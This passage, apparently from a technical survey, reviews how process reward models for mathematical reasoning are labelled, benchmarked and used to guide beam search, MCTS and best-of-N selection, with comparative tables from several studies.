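1. Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers.
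2. A script splits each solution into steps at the blank lines.
3. A model completes the solution eight times from the end of each step, and answer matching marks the results.
4. The results give each step a soft label (the share that succeed) or a hard one (1 if any succeeds).
5. The team discards every step after the first one labelled 0.

With eight rollouts, a soft label is noisy and can take only nine values. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* treats the label as a draw from a binomial distribution and trains the scorer to predict a probability for each possible value. This improved best-of-N and beam search by about one or two points.

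A language model can also judge the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct analyse a solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error it finds. This needs no sampled completions, but the judge's mathematical ability limits how accurate the labels can be.

Programs can check some steps. GroundedPRM (2025) sends steps to an external mathematics tool and combines the results with outcomes from a tree search. FoVer (2025) uses formal tools to label the steps of solutions in logic and theorem proving, then tests whether a PRM trained on these labels also works on ordinary text. Such labels are very reliable where the tool applies, but much of an informal solution, such as choosing which cases to consider, is hard to translate into something a tool can check.

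### A false step that rollouts approve

One MATH problem is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. A small Qwen model correctly subtracted 360° to get $\cos 208°$. It then used a false identity, $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$, and got $\cos 28°$. The right answer is 152, because $\cos 208° = \cos(360° - 208°)$.

Suppose three models of different strengths each complete this solution eight times from the correct subtraction and eight times from the false identity. The success rates are invented.

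| Finishing model | Value after the correct step | Value after the false step | Chance that the correct step is labelled 1 | Chance that the false step is labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.01 | 57% | 8% |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.05 | over 99% | 34% |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.60 | over 99% | over 99% |

The weak model usually goes wrong after the correct step, so its rollouts often mark that step as incorrect. The strong model often repairs the solution after the false step, using the fact that $\cos 208°$ is negative while $\cos 28°$ is positive, so its rollouts mark the false step as correct. None of the three can reliably label both steps.

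Soft labels don't solve the problem, because the middling model gives the correct step an average label of 0.60 and the strong model gives the false step the same label. More rollouts make hard labels worse at catching errors, because there are more chances for one to correct the error by luck. With 64 rollouts, the middling model would label the false step correct 96% of the time.

### Solutions with marked errors

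The cosine solution comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models find errors. It has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and another model adjusted the paragraph breaks to make the steps similar in size.

Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases. The labels stop at the first error because it is often unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise should count as correct.

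A model must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. For a PRM, the first step scored below a cut-off counts as its answer. If $a_e$ is the accuracy on solutions with errors and $a_c$ the accuracy on fully correct ones, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions a model approves and the share of errors it locates, so it is low for a model that approves or rejects nearly everything. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors. Its $F_1$ was 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two rates would have been 49.5.

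ProcessBench also shows how often flawed reasoning reaches a right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models that wrote these solutions are now old, but the problem has probably not disappeared. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of language models read 1,920 solutions that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for AIME 2026 and reported at least one defect in 505 of the 1,536 with correct answers. People did not check these reports, so some may be false alarms.

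### Comparing the sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. They tested each one on ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
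| Language model as judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest examples, although they covered only MATH problems. The second and third rows give the most direct comparison because rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions. The human labels were for different solutions, and they have an advantage because ProcessBench also uses human judgements.

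How rollout labels compare with the other sources depends on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the team's rollout labels gave the best $F_1$ of all, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On the harder Omni-MATH, they gave 19.8 against 44.3, and the rollout-trained PRM located 12% of the errors and reported an error in 46% of the correct solutions. A PRM that had learned to estimate value would make this kind of mistake, since even a correct step on a very hard problem usually leaves a low chance of success.

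The four PRMs had nearly the same best-of-8 accuracy, and none beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The human-labelled PRM was the best at finding errors but scored slightly lower on best-of-8 than both PRMs trained on the team's own data.

The team then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM matched the judge-trained one on ProcessBench and clearly beat the rollout-trained one. The filter reduces the compute needed for training but not for labelling, because the team has to label every solution with both methods before deciding whether to keep it.

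Hard and soft labels performed about equally on three million unfiltered examples, but hard labels did much better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. When a correct step gets a soft label below 1, the PRM learns to treat it as partly wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise hid this harm before filtering. Requiring more than one successful rollout before labelling a step correct also lowered performance. A stricter threshold would catch more errors that later steps repair, but it would mislabel more correct steps on hard problems. With hard labels and filtering, the team's final 7B and 72B PRMs scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

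### The drift towards final answers

In best-of-N selection, one low step score can keep a solution from being chosen, and four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N pushes them towards judging answers instead of reasoning. Best-of-N tests count only the final answer, so a PRM does better if it approves a right answer with a flawed derivation, and worse if it prefers a sound derivation with a slip in the last line.

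Rollout labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning. The value of a failed solution must reach 0 by the end, so a perfect value estimate would also give its lowest score at the last step. If so, the last score should also be the best for choosing among solutions. The team found this in PRMs it had trained on rollout labels, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better with human or judge labels. Its results for published models are less clear, with Math-Shepherd's own PRM scoring 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the lowest.

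Most PRMs were poor at detecting errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Of the 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 28%, and no other earlier PRM exceeded 21%. The team's filtered PRMs reached 56% and 65%.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

It is also possible to get step scores without labelling any steps. The 2025 method PRIME (short for *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*) trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ to judge complete solutions through its own probabilities. The score of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is

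$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises this score for accepted solutions and lowers it for rejected ones. Since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum. The score of step $t$ is the part of the sum that belongs to its tokens:

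$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

If the trained model gives a step a probability of 30% and the reference gives it 10%, the step scores $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$.

The scores up to a prefix $s$ add up to a kind of value. Over the reference model's own continuations, the ratio of the two models' probabilities averages exactly 1, so the running total equals

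$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s\bigr].$$

This is an average of the final scores that gives extra weight to the best continuations, especially when $\beta$ is small. It therefore lies between the reference model's average result and its best possible one. The identity holds for any $\pi_\phi$, so it does not guarantee that the final scores are right. Like rollout labels, the step scores reflect how well the continuations succeed rather than whether the step itself is correct.

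The approach is attractive for reinforcement learning because every batch of checked solutions provides new labels, so the scorer can be updated as the policy changes. The published results on error detection are weak. Zhang and colleagues evaluated two released models of this type, which scored about 31 on ProcessBench and marked more than half of the correct GSM8K solutions as containing errors. Their best-of-8 accuracy, about 62%, was the lowest of any PRM tested. These figures are little evidence of how useful the scores are during training, which was PRIME's purpose.

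### Scoring progress under another model

Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a step should earn credit for progress, measured by a second model that they call the prover. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\mu$ for the prover, a step's score is

$$V^{\pi}(s \oplus a) + \alpha\bigl[V^{\mu}(s \oplus a) - V^{\mu}(s)\bigr].$$

The first term is the policy's chance of success after the step, and the bracketed term is the prover's advantage, weighted by $\alpha$. Learned scorers estimate both.

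The prover has to differ from the policy because, in reinforcement learning, adding the policy's own advantages to the final rewards changes only the size of the update. A prover's advantages are also all near 0 if it is so weak that it fails after almost every step, or so strong that it succeeds after almost every step. In a simplified setting with exact values, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the policy's possible steps, and falls when the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps are good.

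They recommend using the policy itself as a simple prover, with $K$ attempts instead of one. If selection among the attempts is perfect, a prefix of value $V$ has value $1 - (1 - V)^K$ under this prover. The table shows how that changes the gap between two possible steps.

| Values of the two steps | Gap for the policy | Gap with 4 attempts | Gap with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
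| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Using four attempts magnifies differences on hard problems and shrinks them on easy ones. The formula always rises with $V$, so this prover can never reverse the order of two steps from the same prefix. It can change only comparisons between different prefixes and the weight that training gives to each step. It also adds no information, because each of its rollouts takes four samples, and for the same number of samples the gap of 0.29 is no easier to distinguish from noise than the original gap of 0.10.

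A different model can supply new information, but it may reward steps that suit the prover better than the policy. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after one step and 60% after another. The first step lowers the prover's chance of success by 0.4, and the second raises it by 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, the steps score 0.5 and 0.9, so the better step for the policy gets the lower score. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues that advantages leave the best policy unchanged does not apply here, because it relies on adding up the advantages along a whole solution, and this method credits each step only with its own advantage.

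Experiments with Google's Gemma models on MATH support the claim that a moderate prover works best. In beam search with the 2-billion-parameter policy, a prover given 4 attempts did better than one given 2 or 32. The 27B policy did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself. In reinforcement learning, progress scores raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and the 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B policy. The method combines two learned scorers, so some of its advantage over value alone in search may come from averaging out their errors.

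*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels steps by relative progress, counting a step as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. A PRM trained on these labels scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. Requiring that the success rate not fall at all gave 72.3, probably because many correct steps are slightly worse than the policy's average or appear so because of noise. The team compared these thresholds on ProcessBench itself, which may inflate the best threshold's score.

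Relative progress can still label a correct step wrong or a false step correct. In the earlier example of 99² − 98², the policy's chance of success starts at 0.60. The correct remark about odd numbers lowers that chance to 0.20, so the rule would label the remark wrong. The false claim that 99² = 9701 raises the chance to 0.70, so the rule would label the claim correct.

### Models that reason before they score

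Zhao and colleagues' model, GenPRM, writes an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it before scoring it. After the program runs, the model receives the result and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the step is correct. The probability of "yes" is the step's score. Averaging the scores from several independent analyses makes the score more reliable.

The team trained the model on 23,000 examples based on MATH problems. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the analyses, and the team discarded about half of the solutions because their rollout labels did not match those of a language-model judge.

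| Model | ProcessBench $F_1$, one analysis | Average of eight analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, same data, no written reasoning | 60.0 | |
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

The written analysis accounts for most of the improvement. A 7B version trained without code still scored 78.8 with eight analyses. The teacher model, QwQ-32B, scored 83.7, so the method largely transfers an existing skill to smaller models rather than improving on it.

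ThinkPRM (2025) also writes out its checking, and it is trained on synthetic analyses whose verdicts agree with PRM800K's human labels. R-PRM (2025) also reasons before scoring. All of these methods lose some of the speed that makes learned scorers attractive. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on AMC competition problems, generating more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using GenPRM at small token budgets. GenPRM did better only at larger budgets.

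### Newer tests and current results

ProcessBench has become a weaker test of the best models. OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9 when the benchmark appeared in 2024. Wang and colleagues, whose panel read the AIME solutions, point out that ProcessBench's problems have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. The benchmark remains difficult for small PRMs. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Alibaba's January 2025 PRMs still had the best overall result, and a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly.

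Several newer tests go beyond finding the first error in a short mathematical solution. PRMBench (2025) labels types of error. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model introduces its errors and people check them. DeltaBench covers long reasoning in science, programming and general subjects. *SAPO* (2026) adds a test for code, although GPT-4o supplied its labels. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests reasoning about sound and lists similar benchmarks for images.

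*Hard2Verify* (2025) is the most demanding of the mathematical tests. It has 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems, many of which require proofs. People labelled every step, counting a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. The usual measure, balanced $F_1$, is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps approved.

| Scorer | Balanced $F_1$ on Hard2Verify |
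|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone, best of three runs | 69.3 |
| Strongest PRMs in the original 2025 evaluation | 35–60 |

All of these results except the last row come from Wang and colleagues in August 2026, and the labs have since released newer models. With the benchmark's own, simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 and the older GPT-5 had scored 85.8, so the top scores barely changed in the year after the benchmark appeared.

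Lower-scoring models mostly miss errors rather than flag correct steps. Opus 4.6 flagged 63% of the wrong steps, and 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong. This is why several readings help. Combining all the steps flagged by the three copies of gpt-oss-120b gave a score of 80.2, so discussion added only about two points. The same three-copy panel scored lower, 61.5, on DeltaBench's longer texts.

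### Finding an error and choosing a step

A model that is much better at detecting errors is not necessarily better at choosing solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared their 72B PRM with an outcome reward model of the same size, which judges whole solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests error detection, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. In best-of-8 selection, accuracy was 69.3% with the PRM and 68.9% with the outcome model.

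Choosing the next step in a search differs even more from finding the first error in a fixed text. A language model that judges a finished solution can read the later steps, where a contradiction may expose an early mistake, but during a search those steps do not exist yet. Candidates for the next step may also differ greatly in value even when all of them are correct, like the three openings for 99² − 98². A test of error detection does not measure whether a model can tell the better ones from the worse.

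Such tests can also underrate a scorer. ProcessBench applies the same cut-off to every problem, so a PRM that gives every step on a hard problem a low score will report errors in correct solutions. It might still rank that problem's candidates in the right order, which is all that beam search needs. The rollout-trained PRM that rejected 46% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions could be more useful in a search than its $F_1$ of 19.8 suggests.

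The solutions in these tests also come from models writing without guidance from the scorer. A search tends to select steps that the scorer badly overrates. Such steps are rare, so a few thousand unguided solutions may contain only a handful, which would hardly affect the average.

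## Search experiments guided by learned scorers

Search experiments test a scorer on partial solutions that its own scores have selected. The most informative ones keep the policy fixed and vary only whether the scores are used to prune partial solutions, to choose among finished ones, or both. In some of these experiments pruning wasted computation, and in others it raised accuracy by several percentage points.

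### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling as the number of solutions grew. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH as policies. They trained OVMs on the policies' own graded solutions and PRMs on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. At each step, beam search generated eight continuations of every prefix and kept the highest-scoring eighth. The team compared the two methods' coverage at the same number of complete solutions.

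Beam search beat repeated sampling with one solution, by more than 20 points in the best case, but with 32 solutions it trailed by roughly 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH. The table shows beam search's lead for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points.

| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
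| OVM, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The deficit at 32 solutions is larger on hard problems, where search is supposed to help most. Part of this trend may be a ceiling effect, since two methods that both solve nearly every easy problem can't differ by much. When the team left level 5 out of the training data for both the policy and the OVM, the lead on level 5 shrank to 1.2 points at one solution, and the deficit at 32 solutions grew to 32.8 points.

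To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs that kept 8 of 64 prefixes at each step. They counted a prefix as viable if any of 16 rollouts from it reached the right answer (any of 4 on GSM8K). In 77–89% of the failed OVM-guided searches, the search had viable prefixes at some step and discarded them all. In the other failures, at some step the policy generated no viable prefixes.

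These figures probably overstate the OVM's errors. Suppose all 64 candidates have a value of 0.005. The test runs 1,024 rollouts from them, so at least one candidate will almost certainly count as viable. But about half the time, all 128 rollouts from the 8 prefixes that the search keeps will fail. Even a scorer with exact values would appear to fail at about half of such steps, because it can't predict which rollouts will succeed by luck. Most of the failed selections occurred at steps with few viable candidates, where luck matters most.

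The first selection of each search provides better evidence of scorer error. As the number of candidates rose to 256, more problems had a viable candidate, but the share of problems on which the scorer kept one barely rose and sometimes fell. More candidates should not make a scorer with exact values worse, but they can do so for a scorer that makes rare but large errors, as the earlier calculation with overrated steps showed.

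Yu and colleagues also tried selecting prefixes at random, giving higher-scoring ones a higher probability. When training excluded level 5 problems, this method kept a viable prefix on those problems 11.2 percentage points more often than the OVM's ranking did. The gain came from the most random setting they tried, in which selection was almost uniform: a prefix with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. The OVM's ranking probably did worse because it filled the eight places with similar prefixes that were all wrong in the same way.

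### Coverage, hidden text and variety

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled solution is correct, which favours repeated sampling over beam search. Without a checker to identify the correct solution, one or two correct answers among 32 would often lose a majority vote. A beam search that finds 20 correct solutions to some problems and none to others has lower coverage, but it may return the right answer more often.

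Comparing the methods by number of complete solutions has the opposite bias, because it ignores the text that beam search discards. To return one solution, beam search writes eight candidates at every step, which is about as much text as eight complete samples. Its early lead therefore comes with about eight times as much text as repeated sampling. To return 32 solutions, it writes about as much text as 256 samples, yet it covered fewer problems than repeated sampling did with 32 samples.

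Pruning also reduces variety. If the scores were random, the 32 prefixes left after ten selections would descend from only about six of the 32 the search first kept. Scores that consistently favour one approach narrow the search faster. This helps if the approach is right, but if it is wrong, every remaining solution fails.

New continuations restore little of the lost variety. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar continuations of the same prefix were during a beam search on GSM8K. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in a language model's representation of the text, where 1 is the maximum. More similar continuations tended to reach fewer distinct answers, with a typical correlation of about −0.5.

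### Pruning and choosing with the same scorer

Cinquin and colleagues ran a more direct test, using the same scorer for pruning and final selection and requiring a single answer from each method. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and Alibaba's 7B PRM as the scorer, on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | How it uses the PRM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | chooses a finished solution by its last score | 72.7% |
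| Beam search, 4 prefixes | prunes after every step | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 1 prefix | takes the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | not at all | 71.4% |
| MCTS | scores the finished solution from each simulation | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | extends the highest-scoring prefix in the whole tree | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. Choosing better among the eight samples could not have gained much. At least one sample was correct 79.8% of the time, so a perfect choice would have beaten majority voting by 8.4 points. Choosing with the PRM beat it by 1.3 points.

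Greedy best-first search may have done so badly because it returns to a short prefix whenever that prefix outscores the longer ones. If scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, the search keeps starting again and may never complete one. A variant designed to favour deeper prefixes reached only 48.1%. However, its published formula multiplies the score by the number of steps remaining, which favours shorter prefixes.

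The PRM's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this decline as evidence that the PRM estimates value poorly at early steps. Some decline is unavoidable even with exact values, because early in a solution the outcome still depends on steps that the policy hasn't written. If half the early prefixes have a value of 0.3 and half 0.7, exact values have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. If later values are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the correlation rises to 0.8.

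The greedy search gives clearer evidence against the PRM. If the PRM's scores were exact, considering more next steps should improve accuracy, but raising the number from 6 to 20 lowered it slightly, to 71.2%. However, the study tested only one policy and one PRM.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that pruning helped. They built a 1.5-billion-parameter value model for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning. Models of four sizes wrote 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 problems. The small model then wrote one rollout from each of four random points in every solution, and the researchers marked the results by answer matching. The value model learned to predict whether a rollout would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit.

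In the search, the policy wrote two continuations of each prefix in blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the value model kept the better half of all the candidates. At the end, a *weighted majority vote* added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total. The next table compares this with a weighted vote over solutions sampled without pruning. It gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions, with a budget of 256 solutions for both methods. (The paper's abstract gives the budget as 64.)

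| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Pruning and weighted vote | Gain from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 |
| Model trained on the same data to rank finished solutions, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| Alibaba's PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 |

Majority voting scored 39.7%, so the value model added 3.5 points by scoring finished solutions and another 2.5 by pruning. The gain from pruning is not much larger than the random variation in the results, which was 1.0 to 1.4 points, but it appeared in all four competitions. Guided search also did better than the same search with randomly chosen blocks at every budget, so the gain came from the scores and not just from the branching. However, pruning helped only when the search ended with a weighted vote, and had no clear advantage when the search returned the single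 highest-scoring solution.

Part of the gain may come from avoiding responses that never finish. Up to half of the small model's unguided responses reached the length limit, and the value model had learned to predict this outcome. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance.

A well-matched scorer can also be useful without pruning. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained a single model to solve problems and to judge whether finished solutions were correct, using the marked solutions that reinforcement learning already produces. On MATH-500, a weighted vote over 512 solutions was about 4 points more accurate with this trained judge than with a similar model prompted to judge without training, and it needed up to 32 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. With GRPO, however, giving more weight to judging raised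 the judge's accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered the policy's accuracy from about 54% to 35%. Another critic-free method largely avoided this tradeoff.

Sareen and colleagues also used a PPO critic to choose among finished solutions. This worked, but less well than using the trained judge. Averaging the critic's predictions over a whole solution worked better than using only the last one, which suggests that individual predictions were noisy.

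### How well the scorer fits the policy

Wang and colleagues trained their value model on rollouts from the policy it guided. Pruning with the two PRMs, which were more than four times as large, gained almost nothing, probably because they had been trained on much shorter solutions. The value model helped less when it guided larger policies. Guided search beat majority voting by 6.0 points with the 1.5B policy, 5.9 with a 7B policy and 1.4 with a 14B policy. On AIME 2025, guided search with the 14B policy scored 7.4 points below majority voting. The budget also fell from 256 solutions to 128 and then 64 as the policies grew, so the mismatch between the value model and the larger policies may not explain the whole decline.

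Training matches a PPO critic to its policy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, reused such critics to guide MCTS in text generation rather than mathematics. In one task, which was to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, the search ran 50 simulations before writing each token. It raised the share of positive continuations from 52% to 87%, while using the critic to choose among 50 complete texts brought no improvement. Human judges saw a smaller difference, rating the text from the search more positive in 49% of comparisons and less positive in 27%.

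This comparison somewhat favours tree search, because it received the actual reward whenever it reached the end of a text, while best-of-50 had only the critic's score. A test on chatbot responses gives better evidence that the critic itself mattered. MCTS with the critic raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753, whereas MCTS with the reward model, which was not trained on this policy's unfinished responses, lowered it to 1.700. Tone is much easier to judge halfway through a text than whether a proof or calculation will succeed, so these results don't conflict with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that a critic for mathematics ranked next steps about as well as guessing for most of training.

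*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that beam search compares both steps that follow the same prefix and prefixes from unrelated attempts. Ratings of individual steps can be enough to compare steps that share a prefix, but beam search also needs a common scale for comparing unrelated attempts, such as the probability of reaching a correct answer, which an OVM tries to predict. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found that an OVM was competitive in beam search, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse. A scorer that combined outcome and step labels did best, beating the OVM by 4.9 points on MATH-500 with the larger scorer and 12 continuations per prefix.

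The fit between scorer and policy can't explain every result. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested one Qwen2.5-based PRM with two policies on MATH-500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N | 61% | 62% |
| MCTS | 71% | 57% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |

Search clearly beat best-of-N for the Qwen policy and clearly lost to it for the Llama policy. When the PRM chose among finished solutions, however, it beat majority voting only for Llama, so better scoring of Qwen's solutions overall doesn't explain the search results. Something about partial solutions must differ between the two policies, but the study doesn't identify it.

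### How often the search prunes

Wang and colleagues tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and 4,096 worked best at each of three budgets. At that size, the search prunes only twice before an average guided response of 11,219 tokens is finished. Pruning after every 50-token line would require more than 200 selections. Fewer selections give the search fewer chances to discard a good solution, and longer blocks give the value model more evidence for each selection. With blocks of 16,384 tokens, however, an average response ends within the first block, so the search does little more than choose among finished solutions. The team tuned the block size on one of the four competitions in its main results, but pruning also helped on the other three.

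Long reasoning may cause a different problem for searches that score individual steps. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Is Not a Race* that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM on long chains of reasoning. The expected quality of steps either rose to a peak and then fell, or fell from the start. The team's method stops the search at the peak, which it estimates from how many standard deviations each PRM score lies from the average of nearby scores. It did better than ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks.

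Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for shallow trees. Their MCTS runs worked best with trees 3 or 5 steps deep and about five branches per prefix. With deeper or wider trees, the scorer had to evaluate more unfinished solutions, and accuracy fell.

### Difficulty and the accuracy a scorer needs

Research on adapting search to difficulty goes back to 2024, when Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. According to Yu and colleagues, that paper found that search with a learned scorer had the largest advantage over repeated sampling on moderately difficult problems. It also adjusted search settings to each problem's estimated difficulty. Wang and colleagues instead used one block size and the same number of continuations per prefix for every problem, so they didn't need to estimate difficulty.

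The policy usually solves easy problems without help, while on the hardest ones good steps are rare and the scorer may fail to recognize them. The level-by-level results for one solution in Yu and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, with the OVM's largest gains at levels 2 to 4.

Li and colleagues sorted MATH-500 problems by how often the policy solved them in ten attempts. With 32 samples, best-of-N did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. MCTS showed the same pattern when the scorer chose the final answer. Much of this result comes from how the problems were sorted. A majority vote is usually wrong on problems the policy solves at most once in ten attempts, so the scorer can hardly do worse. But the vote is almost always right on problems the policy solves nine times in ten, so the scorer can rarely improve on it.

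As the number of samples grew, the scorer's top-rated answer more often changed from right to wrong. The wrong solutions it rated highest usually had answers that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Sampling more randomly from the policy lowered best-of-N's accuracy, while majority voting and coverage remained stable except at the highest randomness settings. Both results are to be expected if the scorer badly overrates a few unusual solutions.

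The team's own method, CRISP, reduces the influence of such solutions by adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. It stops early if all the solutions agree, and otherwise generates new solutions from the opening steps of the highest-scoring ones. With the PRM, it reached 76% on MATH-500 for the Qwen policy and 67% for the Llama policy, better than any method in the table above. Like Wang and colleagues' search, it combines limited guidance of unfinished solutions with a weighted vote at the end.

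Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, studied how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to be useful. Their policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. They simulated scorers of different accuracies by randomly inverting a chosen share of scores based on the correct answer. Results from choosing among finished programs improved in direct proportion to the scorer's accuracy. Tree search did worse than this simpler method at accuracies of 80% or less and began to do better at 90%.

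The search design helps explain the high threshold. The policy completed each partial program several times, and the search gave the partial program the highest score of any completion. If all five completions of a bad partial program are wrong, a scorer that inverts 20% of its scores gives at least one of them a high score 67% of the time, and a scorer that inverts 10% does so 41% of the time. Averaging the scores would make the search less sensitive to single errors, so the 90% threshold may not apply to other designs. The simulated errors were also independent, unlike those of a real scorer.

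GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct program over an incorrect one 94% of the time on GSM8K and about 76% of the time on database queries. No other scorer in the comparison exceeded 73% on any task. With real scorers, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods for a negligible gain. The models tested are now old, but the results with simulated scorers don't depend on them.

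### Accuracy for the same amount of computation

Many comparisons give each method the same number of solutions or simulations, which can hide large differences in computation. In Li and colleagues' tests on MATH, best-of-N used 11,550 tokens per problem, MCTS 18,014 and beam search 27,012. Beam search scored 12 points higher than best-of-N with the Qwen policy, but it used 2.3 times as many tokens and took 4.6 times as long. CRISP used 11,535 tokens, about the same as best-of-N, so its higher accuracy required no additional text. Liu and colleagues estimate that MCTS needs about two model evaluations per simulation for each token, so 50 simulations make it roughly 100 times slower than ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the difference.

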